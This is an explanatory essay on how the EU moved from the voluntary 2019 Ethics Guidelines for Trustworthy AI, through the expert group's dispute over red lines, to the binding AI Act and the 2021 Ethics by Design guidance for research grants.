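# How the EU moved from ethics guidelines to binding AI law

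## The 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a voluntary framework, with no fines for non-compliance, for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence in the European Union. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 52 people appointed by the European Commission in June 2018, wrote the guidelines in nine months and published them on 8 April 2019. In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a law with prohibitions and fines. Officials and critics have disagreed about whether the guidelines helped prepare for that law, delayed it, or were too weak without it.

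### The institutions and the choice of guidelines

Three institutions make most EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes it. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the proposal, and both must agree before it becomes law. A regulation is the strongest kind of law this process produces because it applies directly in every member state. Guidelines, codes and recommendations are called soft law because ignoring them carries no legal penalty. The Commission can obtain them without a vote in Parliament or the Council, so they arrive much faster.

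In April 2018 the Commission presented an AI strategy with three aims: more investment, preparation for social and economic change, and a suitable "ethical and legal framework". Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) why the strategy included ethics guidelines. Denmark, Finland, the United Kingdom and Germany had all begun their own ethics exercises, and a company operating across the single market could not easily tell which principles to follow. The Commission wanted one European set that was more practical than the existing lists.

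The European Commission also believed that much of the law was already in place. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the policy paper that accompanied the guidelines, points to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the new Cybersecurity Act as parts of a strong legal framework on which ethics guidelines could build. The Commission was open about a commercial motive too. It expected customers to take up AI more readily if they trusted it, and European firms to profit from a reputation for trustworthy products.

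The Commission was not refusing to legislate. Smuha points out that it never announced a moratorium on new rules, that it was speeding up reviews of existing rules to account for AI, and that in 2018 it set up a separate expert group on liability. It also asked the 52 experts for policy and investment recommendations, which could include advice on new law. But the guidelines came first, and that order became part of the later dispute.

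### From rights to a checklist

The guidelines descend from the abstract to the concrete. They start from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. From these the group derived four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. The principles in turn yield seven requirements:

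- human agency and oversight: people keep making their own informed choices and can supervise the system
- robustness and safety: the system copes with errors and attacks, and has a fallback for when it fails
- privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and check the quality of their data sets
- transparency: people can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI
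- fairness: the system avoids unjust bias and works for users of every ability
- societal and environmental well-being: developers weigh the effects on democracy, social life and nature
- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress

At the lowest level stands an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for the people building or running a system.

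Transparency shows how the levels connect. Suppose that a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) includes respect for democracy, justice and the rule of law among its rights, and the group took this to include a right to appeal against an AI system's decision or have it reviewed. An applicant can hardly appeal if she does not know why the bank refused her, so the right leads to the principle of explicability. The requirement of transparency then divides the principle into three tasks. The bank should keep records of the data and steps behind each decision (traceability), be able to give the applicant reasons she can follow (explainability), and tell her that an AI system is involved and what its limits are (communication). The assessment list includes questions for the bank's developers,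 such as whether they have made sure that users can get an understandable explanation of an outcome. If the answer is no, the developers know what to fix, but nothing obliges them to fix it.

The example also exposes a technical weakness, since nobody in 2019 could reliably extract reasons from a large neural network. The group admitted in its draft that records may show how a decision came about without showing why. A bank could therefore log everything and still be unable to explain its decision. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, complained that words like "traceability" and "auditability" glossed over the problem. Sabine Köszegi of the Vienna University of Technology concluded more mildly that explainability needed more research.

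The group defined trustworthy AI as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covered social as well as technical soundness, because a well-meant system can still do damage. The guidelines gave guidance only on ethics and robustness. They assumed compliance with existing law, the only one of the three components that courts can enforce. The draft definition had just two parts, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and treated obeying the law as part of ethical purpose. Commenters objected that this blurred the difference between legal and moral duties, and at worst invited companies to offer ethical commitments in place of legal compliance. According to Smuha, a small "legal task force" of members then went through the text to separate legal duties from moral ones. The group therefore added "lawful" to the definition partly to guard against this misuse of the document.

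### The drafting and the pilot

The group had a tight timetable. It first met on 28 June 2018 and had to give the Commission a draft by the end of that year and a final text by March 2019. It also had to write the policy recommendations. Smuha compares it with another Commission expert group, on digital change in labour markets, which also had nine months but only nine members.

The draft appeared on 18 December 2018 with five principles and ten requirements. A six-week consultation drew more than 500 comments, and representatives of the member states added theirs at a meeting in January. Some readers found the draft's tone too negative, while others found it too optimistic. Others asked what to do when two requirements conflict, as when a developer needs sensitive personal data to check for bias. In response to the feedback, the group added a section on trade-offs, dropped the principle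 of beneficence ("do good"), and condensed the ten requirements into seven. The Commission welcomed the final guidelines on the day of publication and declared its support for the seven requirements, while noting that the guidelines created no new legal obligations.

The assessment list was the least finished part of the guidelines. The group had meant to test it on several use cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so it proposed that the Commission organise a pilot after publication. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three sources of feedback: a survey open to everyone who registered, in-depth interviews with selected organisations, and comments on the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. The Commission later counted more than 350 participating organisations. In July 2020 the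 group presented the revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), as a document and a prototype web tool. Organisations use ALTAI to assess their own AI systems.

The pilot was poorly designed for testing whether voluntary ethics works. The Commission had announced that it would evaluate the "workability and feasibility" of the guidelines, and the three channels suited that purpose. They could show whether practitioners found the questions clear, relevant to their sector and possible to answer. None of them involved inspecting an AI system, checking an organisation's answers from outside, or comparing firms that used the list with firms that did not, so the pilot did not establish whether the list changed what anybody built. Participants also volunteered, which probably favoured those already interested in ethics.

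### The dispute over red lines

The bitterest argument in the group concerned uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. The fullest account comes from Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, a piece of reporting that the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English. They interviewed Metzinger and other members. Early on, Metzinger says, the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online fashion retailer Zalando, to define such red lines. The two held several workshops and came back with four areas:

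- autonomous weapons, including research on them
- the scoring of citizens, as practised in China
- automated identification of people by face recognition
- AI systems that conceal what they are

Industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" itself to be removed, and the final version contains neither that term nor "non-negotiable". Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, names Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl as a driving force behind this push. Bonefeld-Dahl headed DigitalEurope, a Brussels trade association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

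The softening had begun before the public saw a draft. The version published in December 2018 already used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" for the relevant section, with a note that members had not agreed on how far the areas in it were a concern. The section covered all four of Metzinger and Bergmann's areas but qualified its concerns about three of them. According to the draft, automatic identification raises "strong concerns" but is sometimes desirable, for instance against fraud or terrorist financing. Large-scale scoring of people's moral character endangers their freedom, "especially" when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose. Autonomous weapons could set off an uncontrollable arms race, but might also reduce collateral damage. The group was firmest on covert AI, writing that a human "always has to know" whether she is dealing with a machine, though it also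 mentioned border cases such as a human voice filtered by AI.

The text was weakened further between December and April. The draft had contained one flat prohibition, in a passage on citizens' rights, that governments should "never" subject citizens to systematic scoring. The final version omits that sentence. The draft had also placed the concerns in the opening chapter, as uses that run counter to the rights and principles set out there. The final text moves them to the very end, after examples of the good that AI can do, and presents them as matters for careful consideration.

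Metzinger's conclusion that the guidelines no longer contained any non-negotiable principle goes too far if taken literally. The new section on trade-offs states that some rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledged this in slides for a talk at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's final drafting meeting. But the rule doesn't name any specific uses. A company selling face recognition has to decide for itself whether its product is unacceptable, and it will probably rarely decide that it is.

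A second deletion divided the group differently. The draft had a subsection on longer-term risks: machines with conscious experience, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and a general AI that improves itself without supervision and drifts away from human values. The group called these scenarios speculative and very improbable, but argued that the possible harm still justified some attention. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the passage stayed. The group moved the scenarios to a footnote and added that many members thought them unrealistic. Smuha recalls that members argued over this until the last hour of the last meeting, and that they often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points. That fits the dispute over long-term risks, where academics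 were on both sides. It fits the dispute over the red lines less well, although Bergmann, who helped draft them, came from a company.

### Ethics washing and the replies

After this episode, Metzinger made a broader accusation of "ethics washing", which his slides defined as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Metzinger's op-ed in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as saying that industry cultivates such debates "to buy time". Häggström had worked with him on passages that the group left out, and shared his disappointment. Metzinger thought politicians, too, sometimes staged such debates as a substitute for rules. He wanted binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate rules.

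The group's membership made the charge more persuasive. Klöver and Fanta count 23 of the 52 experts as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and 26, exactly half, with trade associations included. They also count four experts in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Metzinger's slides list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with no separate category for trade associations, so the industry share depends on how the three trade association members are classified. Pachl thought the group was "too industry-dominated". By her count, the software company SAP had three voices: its own expert, DigitalEurope, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection. Pachl also considered voluntary guidelines "far too little"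 whoever wrote them, because consumers needed an answer on product safety, data protection and liability when an AI system causes harm.

Yet Metzinger also praised the guidelines. In the op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also "the best in the world on the subject". He thought their basis in European fundamental rights was excellent and that the United States and China had nothing comparable, but he complained that the concrete substance had gone. He also dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense" because only people can deserve trust. The group had addressed that objection in its revision, explaining that the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the machine.

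Smuha argues that the criticism was misdirected, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. In her view, ethics and law are both necessary but neither is sufficient, and the guidelines were one step towards a wider system of governance. The guidelines state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation. She adds that the group worked by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that every member was free to publish a dissent. No member, including Metzinger and Pachl, published one.

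This is a good answer to the complaint that the guidelines were not binding, but a weaker one to the complaint about the red lines. A consensus rule stops a faction from imposing a text, but it also helps a determined faction keep something out. The group's rules allowed a vote when consensus failed, so industry had no formal veto, though with half the seats it hardly needed one. Industry's version of events is missing from the public argument. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment when Klöver and Fanta asked her about the deletion, and their account relies mainly on members who opposed the deletion. Smuha was defending a process she had coordinated.

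Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time, and that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The pause caused little delay. In its December draft, the group had promised its policy recommendations for May 2019, and it published them on 26 June. In them, it called on the EU to explore binding rules for the same "critical concerns" that it had declined to call red lines.

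## Why the Commission chose binding law, 2019 to 2021

The expert group had previously addressed companies, but its policy and investment recommendations of 26 June 2019 addressed lawmakers. Many of the 33 recommendations were about competitiveness, but some called for law. VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes the group as writing that governments might have to "provide appropriate safeguards to protect individuals and society" and that pervasive AI surveillance would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study behind the later proposal for a law, the group also recommended a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, which it had dropped from its guidelines.

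The group also wanted to require companies to assess any AI system that might significantly affect human lives. The British trade association techUK objected in *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* that the experts had in places overlooked existing law and risked burdening small firms needlessly. The digital rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi sat in the group, argued in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights.

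### From a pledge to a proposal

Three weeks later, Ursula von der Leyen (2019) promised in *A Union that strives for more*, her programme as candidate for Commission president, to "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. She argued that with the GDPR Europe had already shown it could combine the wide use of data with "high privacy, security, safety and ethical standards", and that many countries had followed. She did not mention the guidelines or claim that they had failed. She also needed votes in Parliament, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, thought her programme as a whole had probably won over some members by taking up Green and Socialist concerns. EDRi doubted that the Commission could draft an AI law in 100 days.

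Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner-designate for digital policy, was vaguer at her confirmation hearing that autumn. According to Digital Watch's *Vestager promises EU ethical rules for AI*, she told members of Parliament that "AI must serve humans" and that the EU could not lead in AI "without ethical guidelines". She promised to consult businesses and not to over-regulate. Her remarks could have described another voluntary text, and Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* reported rumours that the initiative would be "relatively hollow".

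EDRi was right about the timetable. The new Commission took office on 1 December 2019, and in February 2020 it published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for consultation. The paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk applications. It drew 1,215 contributions by one count in the impact assessment and more than 1,250 by another. The Commission broke down many of the answers by group, and the table gives the share of each group that considered a risk of AI important or very important.

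| Group | Safety | Discrimination | Breaches of fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized enterprises | 72% | 76% | 85% |
| Large businesses | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| Academic and research institutions | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Civil society organisations | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| EU citizens | 73% | 78% | 83% |

Few respondents thought existing law could deal with these concerns. Only 2% of academic and research institutions and almost no civil society organisations thought so. Among small and medium-sized enterprises, 16% thought existing law was sufficient, 37% saw gaps in it and 40% wanted new legislation. Most large businesses also found current law insufficient.

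The groups disagreed more about how far a new law should reach. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) records that industry and public authorities wanted to limit mandatory requirements to high-risk applications, whereas citizens and civil society were more likely to oppose that limit. Among citizens, 55.4% favoured a ban on face recognition and similar identification systems in public places, compared with 29.5% of civil society organisations. Businesses were more permissive or had no opinion. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't represent Europeans in general, but they do show that industry was not united against a new law.

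In February 2017, more than a year before the expert group existed, Parliament urged the Commission to examine AI and robotics and to legislate where necessary. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 recommended a law that would secure the benefits of AI and protect ethical principles. Parliament's requirements for high-risk AI included gender equality, environmental sustainability and a right to seek redress. Parliament's research service estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, and the Commission repeated these figures in its own case. But the estimate compares a common framework with fragmented national action, so it doesn't show whether binding rules work better than voluntary ones.

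### The options and the rejected label

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its accompanying impact assessment lists six problems: risks to safety, risks to fundamental rights, authorities without the means to check AI systems, legal uncertainty for businesses, public mistrust, and diverging national rules. In the assessment's baseline scenario, where the EU passed no AI law, reviews of product safety law would continue and the EU would go on promoting soft law. Companies might report on their own compliance, industry might agree on a single set of principles, and standards bodies might build voluntary standards on the 2019 guidelines.

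The Commission expected that, without new EU legislation, companies would adopt more ethics principles to reassure customers. It did not expect these principles to earn much trust, because people affected by an AI system could not enforce them and "no external party or regulator is actually empowered to check" whether companies respected them. Consumers would also have to work out which of many promises applied to which product.

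The Commission pointed to face recognition as an example of how mistrust could damage a market. In March 2020 a forecaster predicted that the market would grow 14.5% a year. By June, after claims of discrimination, IBM had stopped selling the technology, and Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to the police. The example shows a market losing public confidence without regulation, but it also shows three large companies restricting a harmful use without being legally required to. It cannot show that they would keep to the restriction once attention moved elsewhere.

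The Commission compared five options with this baseline:

- a voluntary label for AI systems that meet EU requirements
- separate rules for particular sectors or uses, such as recruitment
- one risk-based act for all sectors, with a few prohibitions and mandatory requirements for high-risk systems
- the same act plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems
- mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk

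The voluntary label was much stronger than the 2019 guidelines. Companies would be free to stay out, but those that joined would have to meet the requirements. National authorities would check them and could suspend the label or impose fines for serious or repeated breaches. Even with this enforcement, the Commission preferred a mandatory scheme to the voluntary one it had designed.

The Commission rejected a voluntary label mainly because nothing guaranteed that the providers of most high-risk systems would apply for it, and people would remain exposed to the systems of those that did not. The label also would not give companies legal certainty, since it would still be unclear how existing law applied to AI. The Commission expected users to trust requirements they could enforce in court more than voluntary commitments. It also expected public pressure for legislation to continue, and thought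 some member states would probably pass laws of their own.

The European Commission therefore rated the label no better than the baseline on three of its four objectives: safety and rights, legal certainty, and enforcement. It gave the label partial credit only for helping the single market. Those ratings are rather harsh, since the Commission accepted elsewhere in the assessment that the label would moderately improve enforcement for labelled systems and might marginally help compliance with fundamental rights. It also called the label proportionate and cost-effective, because companies would join only if they expected to gain. It had no estimate of how many would join, so its projected compliance cost for the label ranges from zero to €3 billion. Even so, the point about coverage is persuasive for high-risk systems, because a provider whose system would fail the requirements has the least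 reason to apply.

Sector-specific rules could fit each use more closely, and the Commission conceded that they would probably control the risks they covered better than a general act. But they would be slow to arrive, might contradict each other and would not cover other uses. Rules for all AI would protect the most people, but compliance would cost an estimated €3 billion by 2025, and verification another €1 billion to €3 billion. Limiting the requirements to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated at 5% to 15% of applications, reduced these figures to between €100 million and €500 million for compliance and around €100 million for verification.

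The Commission chose the risk-based act with voluntary codes. It decided against a label for low-risk systems, although the Council, 14 member states and Parliament had all asked for one and 50.5% of respondents thought it useful. The Commission thought a label could be too complex and costly for small firms, and that customers might confuse it with the CE mark that high-risk systems would carry to show they met EU requirements.

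The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which examines impact assessments before publication, rejected the draft impact assessment in December 2020. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the draft focused too much on the legal form of the options and too little on their content, offered an incomplete set and did not explain why it discarded some. The Board also wanted a firm justification for the prohibited practices. It approved a revised version in March 2021, but still found the cost figures poorly justified. The costs were fairly detailed, but the annexed table of benefits lists the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable".

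### What survived from the guidelines

The act built on the guidelines, from which the European Commission derived five requirements for high-risk systems: data quality and governance, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and security. Human oversight, transparency and robustness carried over almost unchanged. The act addressed fairness mainly through its rules on data, on the theory that representative data reduce discrimination, and accountability mainly through documentation. Because the GDPR already covered privacy, the Commission did not make it a separate requirement.

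The Commission dropped societal and environmental well-being from the mandatory requirements because it considered the principle "too vague for a legal act" and too difficult for providers to put into practice. It gave the same reason for omitting social responsibility and gender equality, which Parliament had proposed. This was a drawback of moving from ethics to law, because a guideline can encourage developers to consider a product's effect on democracy, but a legal requirement must be specific enough for an inspector to check. The Commission left the aims that were hardest to define in voluntary codes, where compliance still depended on goodwill.

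### Is soft ethics insufficient?

The Commission's reasons belong to a wider argument that voluntary ethics cannot reliably protect people from harmful AI. It has four premises:

1. Voluntary rules bind only those who are willing to accept them.
2. Nobody outside an organisation checks whether it keeps its promises, or punishes it for breaking them.
3. Broad principles do not settle what to do when they conflict.
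4. The people whom a system harms gain no rights that they can enforce.

Voluntary rules bind only the companies willing to follow them. How much this matters depends on how many companies are unwilling and how dangerous their products are, and the European Commission had no figure for this. It described its requirements as already standard practice for many diligent businesses. This can support either side of the argument, since a law would cost those businesses little but they needed it least. The case for binding law therefore rests on the remaining firms. The Commission's assessment gives examples of harmful systems from such firms but does not estimate how many of these firms there are.

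The 2019 guidelines had no checks or penalties, although a voluntary scheme can have them, as the proposed label shows. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, explains why their absence matters. He observes that AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, but that doctors work within institutions that help put such principles into practice. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, have a long professional tradition and tested ways of applying principles to cases, and can lose their licence or face a malpractice suit. AI developers had little of this, and their employers' interests could conflict with the public's. The comparison supports the claim that principles alone are insufficient, but it does not by itself justify an EU regulation. Some of medicine's safeguards come from its being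 a profession, and one of Mittelstadt's own proposals is to license the developers of high-risk systems.

Mittelstadt also makes the best case for the premise about conflicts, arguing that almost everyone can endorse fairness or autonomy because the words hide disagreement about what they require. The guidelines' section on trade-offs fits that description, since it leaves the decision to the developer. A statute adds someone with the authority to decide and a procedure for challenging the decision, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The European Commission expected that authorities would still have to work out when a particular system was "sufficiently accurate, robust or transparent", and that technical standards would supply much of the detail.

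The Commission's proposal only partly addressed the lack of enforceable rights. The guidelines had promised redress, and Parliament wanted it in the law, but the Commission left it out, pointing to existing rights under the GDPR and a separate liability law it planned to propose. The proposal's documentation duties would make it easier for an injured person to prove a case under other laws. But if the absence of new rights for affected people is a weakness of non-binding ethics guidelines, it is also, to some extent, a weakness of the law the Commission preferred.

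In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code changes the decisions of people who do read it. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical decision about software. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and observed no effect when they compared these participants' answers with those of a control group.

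The experiment is good evidence that handing people a code is not enough, but weaker evidence about the EU guidelines. Participants answered hypothetical questions after one brief encounter with a general code, with no manager, deadline or colleague involved. A sample of 168 could also miss a small effect. The expert group's assessment list asks teams to go through a specific system question by question. McNamara and his colleagues did not test anything like this, so their results don't show whether it works better than a code.

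### The replies

Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group, would say that the argument misunderstands the purpose of soft ethics. *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018) separates hard ethics, the moral reasoning that makes or changes law, from soft ethics, which concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires. A bank that obeys every lending rule still has to make choices about whom its system serves badly, and legislators cannot make all of those choices in advance. On this view, the fact that soft ethics cannot replace law is not a criticism of it.

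This reply is right about the division of labour, and the Commission's choice of a binding act plus voluntary codes has much the same structure. But Floridi's account depends on the law already being adequate. Where the law has gaps, companies that merely comply with it can still cause serious harm, and the Commission claimed to have found such gaps. His distinction therefore defends the guidelines against the charge that they are useless, but does little to weaken the case for legislation.

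Industry's objections concerned timing and cost. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in *Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation* that overregulation could hinder innovation and investment, and techUK's objection about existing law raised a similar concern. In a survey of 500 German companies that the European Commission cites, 54% thought that regulating AI inhibits innovation, but 87% favoured a risk-based approach to regulation. The Commission estimated that the rules would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system, which cost €170,000 to develop, and up to €7,500 more if an outside body had to check it. It admitted that support measures would not completely offset these costs for small firms. Its own Board doubted the figures, so the objection about cost remained unresolved in 2021.

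The objection that nobody had given the guidelines a chance is the hardest to dismiss, because of the dates. When von der Leyen made her pledge, the guidelines were three months old and the pilot of their assessment list had been running for three weeks. The pilot ended on the day she took office. The group had written the guidelines without inspectors or penalties, and no trial was needed to establish that. But only a trial could show how many companies would follow them anyway, and the pilot did not measure this.

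### The grounds for the decision

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission based its case for legislation on gaps in existing law, expected harms and the prospect of diverging national rules. It did not rely on evidence that the guidelines were failing, though it had had two years to look for some. It mentioned the 350 organisations in the guidelines' pilot to support the requirements, as a sign that practitioners had worked with them.

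The evidence for gaps and harms included actual cases. A Finnish tribunal had prohibited a credit company from using certain statistical methods in its lending decisions, a Dutch court had ruled against a system for detecting welfare fraud, and data protection authorities had stopped face recognition in schools. These cases show that AI was already harming people or infringing their rights, but also that existing law worked in these instances once someone noticed the problem. The Commission answered that many victims never learn that an AI system was involved, and that courts and regulators usually act only after a system is in use. Both points are plausible, but they concern weaknesses in existing law, and the cases do not show whether a company following the guidelines would have behaved differently.

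The fear of diverging national laws was mostly about the future. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had recommended five levels of regulation, and Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were considering binding rules. Several of the measures already under way were voluntary: a Danish data ethics seal, a Maltese certification scheme and Finnish recommendations on self-regulation. The European Commission still had a legal reason to stress the danger. It based most of the proposal on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules to remove obstacles within the single market. To use that power, the Commission had to show that national rules were likely to diverge, but not that voluntary ethics had failed.

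## The 2021 Ethics by Design guidance for EU-funded research

While Parliament and the Council were considering the AI Act, the Commission was promoting Ethics by Design, a voluntary method for building AI ethically. The method turns ethical principles into tasks for developers at each stage of building a system. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey, explains it to applicants for grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Dainow and Brey had developed the method in SHERPA and SIENNA, two EU-funded projects on the ethics of AI. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, a recommendation to the Commission's research officials, says the method was needed because researchers in EU programmes knew little about the ethical problems of AI and had little guidance on them, so the EU risked funding harmful systems.

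The guidance is dated 25 November 2021, seven months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so the Commission cannot have proposed the Act because the guidance had failed. The guidance was not a reaction to the proposal either, since work on the method began in 2019 and by March 2021 the guidance was "to be published soon", according to the first version of the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), a guide for grant applicants.

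### From principles to tasks

The method has five layers. The top layer consists of ethical principles, and the second of requirements a system must meet to respect them. The third consists mostly of tasks for developers. The fourth is the development methodology the team already uses, such as Agile, in which programmers build a system in short, repeated rounds. The team assigns each task to a step in that methodology. The fifth layer consists of practical tools, such as datasheets that help a team assess the ethical characteristics of its data. The expert group's assessment list contained questions for developers about their system, and Ethics by Design adds specific tasks and when to do them.

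The six principles are respect for human agency; privacy and data governance; fairness; individual, social and environmental well-being; transparency; and accountability and oversight. They cover six of the expert group's seven requirements, but place human oversight under accountability instead of agency. The seventh, robustness and safety, no longer has its own heading, although several tasks deal with security and physical harm. The guidance keeps social and environmental well-being, which the Commission had dropped from the AI Act's mandatory requirements as too vague.

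Dainow and Brey divide development into six phases, which a team can repeat or rearrange, and give each phase its own tasks.

| Phase | Tasks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Ask outside stakeholders which ethical issues they see |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Check whether the planned techniques allow enough transparency |
| High-level design | 21 | Include a spoken "emergency stop" if a voice-controlled system could hurt someone |
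| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Test imported data for bias |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Check the algorithms for bias |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Try to predict the consequences of running the system |

Two thirds of the 63 tasks belong to the two design phases, while only two tasks belong to the phase where the team decides the system's purpose. Developers therefore get much more help with building a system well than with deciding whether to build it.

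For example, a Horizon Europe project building a chatbot to advise people on housing benefit would have to make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, under the principle of transparency. When specifying its requirements, the team would check its plans against this principle and add a notice to the chatbot's requirements. In the high-level design, it would look for features that could lead users to mistake the chatbot for a human, such as a first name and a photograph. A label may not be enough, since some people do not know what the word "chatbot" means. The programmers would build the notice during detailed design. In testing, the team would check that the notice appears and that users have understood it. If they have not, the team should treat the failure as seriously as a software bug and keep working until it is fixed.

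The user test is the most valuable step. The AI Act later made disclosure a legal duty, but a developer who focuses only on displaying a notice may never find out that users overlook it.

### A recommended method and a compulsory review

In places the guidance reads like a statute. Dainow and Brey write "MUST" in capitals throughout their requirements, and they say that a system for approving personal loans must be able to explain each decision. According to the disclaimer, however, the document is not official EU guidance. It creates no new obligations for researchers, and applicants do not have to use the method. The text is also not fully edited. The page on privacy still contains what appear to be two reviewers' comments, one of which begins "I think that the section will be of added value".

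The ethics review of grant applications, by contrast, is compulsory. Applicants start with a table of ethics issues, and slides by Karatzas (2022) note that the Commission added AI to it for Horizon Europe. If a project involves AI, applicants must explain how people will learn that they are dealing with AI, how the team will avoid bias and respect fundamental rights, and how it will handle the remaining risks. Further questions cover discrimination, influence on human decisions, and harm to society or the environment.

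In the July 2021 version of its guide, the European Commission warns that the applicant's self-assessment will become part of the grant agreement and may create obligations that can be checked, reviewed or audited. The guide also recommends Ethics by Design, which it says will "greatly facilitate" compliance. Applicants can choose another approach, but if a team promises in its self-assessment to carry out particular Ethics by Design tasks, the grant agreement may oblige it to do so, even though the guidance itself does not.

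The 2021 guide was still in use nineteen months after the AI Act entered into force. Fernandez-Ranada (2026), in *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a set of slides for a meeting on 4 March, describes the review. Ethics experts screen the proposals and clear those that raise no ethics issues. Researchers must deal with ordinary issues themselves under national and European law, while the screeners send serious or complex cases to at least four external experts. These experts can clear a proposal, with or without conditions, or ask for more information. They can also require an independent ethics adviser or a check while the project is running. They can declare a proposal ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which takes place in exceptional cases.

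Fernandez-Ranada presents Ethics by Design as a way to answer the question about discrimination. One of his examples is checking an algorithm with counterfactual evaluation, which could mean changing a person's sex in the data to see whether the result changes.

### Claims, limits and criticisms

Proponents of the method argue that design choices are not morally neutral. An app that collects and passes on personal information without consent violates its users' privacy almost regardless of how they use it. Proponents also believe that engineers generally lack the skills to recognise and analyse ethical problems, so they consider it more effective to give engineers a list of tasks than to ask them to deliberate about philosophy.

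Dainow and Brey have since acknowledged that designing for a value makes the finished system more likely to respect it but cannot guarantee this, because so much depends on where and how people use the system. The requirements also need interpretation. "Safe to use" means different things for a surgical robot and a music recommender, and they deliberately kept such wording general because they could not foresee every application. In the guidance itself, they wrote more confidently that the method, "if rigorously applied", should prevent ethical issues from arising at the testing stage.

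The authors have replied to three criticisms, the first of which is that the method fixes its values in advance. They answer that the six values reflect a broad international consensus, seen in the principles of UNESCO and the OECD among others, and that developers can add or remove values. This is a fair defence of the list, but it does less to settle what the values mean. As Mittelstadt points out, people can agree on a word while disagreeing about what it requires. The authors leave each organisation to decide, for example, whether fairness in a lending system means approving equal shares of two groups or holding both to the same income threshold.

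Another criticism is that working through tasks leaves too little room for reflection. The authors reply that tasks can deal with routine issues, such as biased data, while an early impact assessment, preferably by an ethicist working with the developers, should uncover issues specific to the project. The distinction is sensible, but the guidance only recommends this assessment, and includes an ethicist only "if available". Without an ethicist, engineers have to spot the project-specific issues themselves, and the authors doubt that most engineers have the skills for this.

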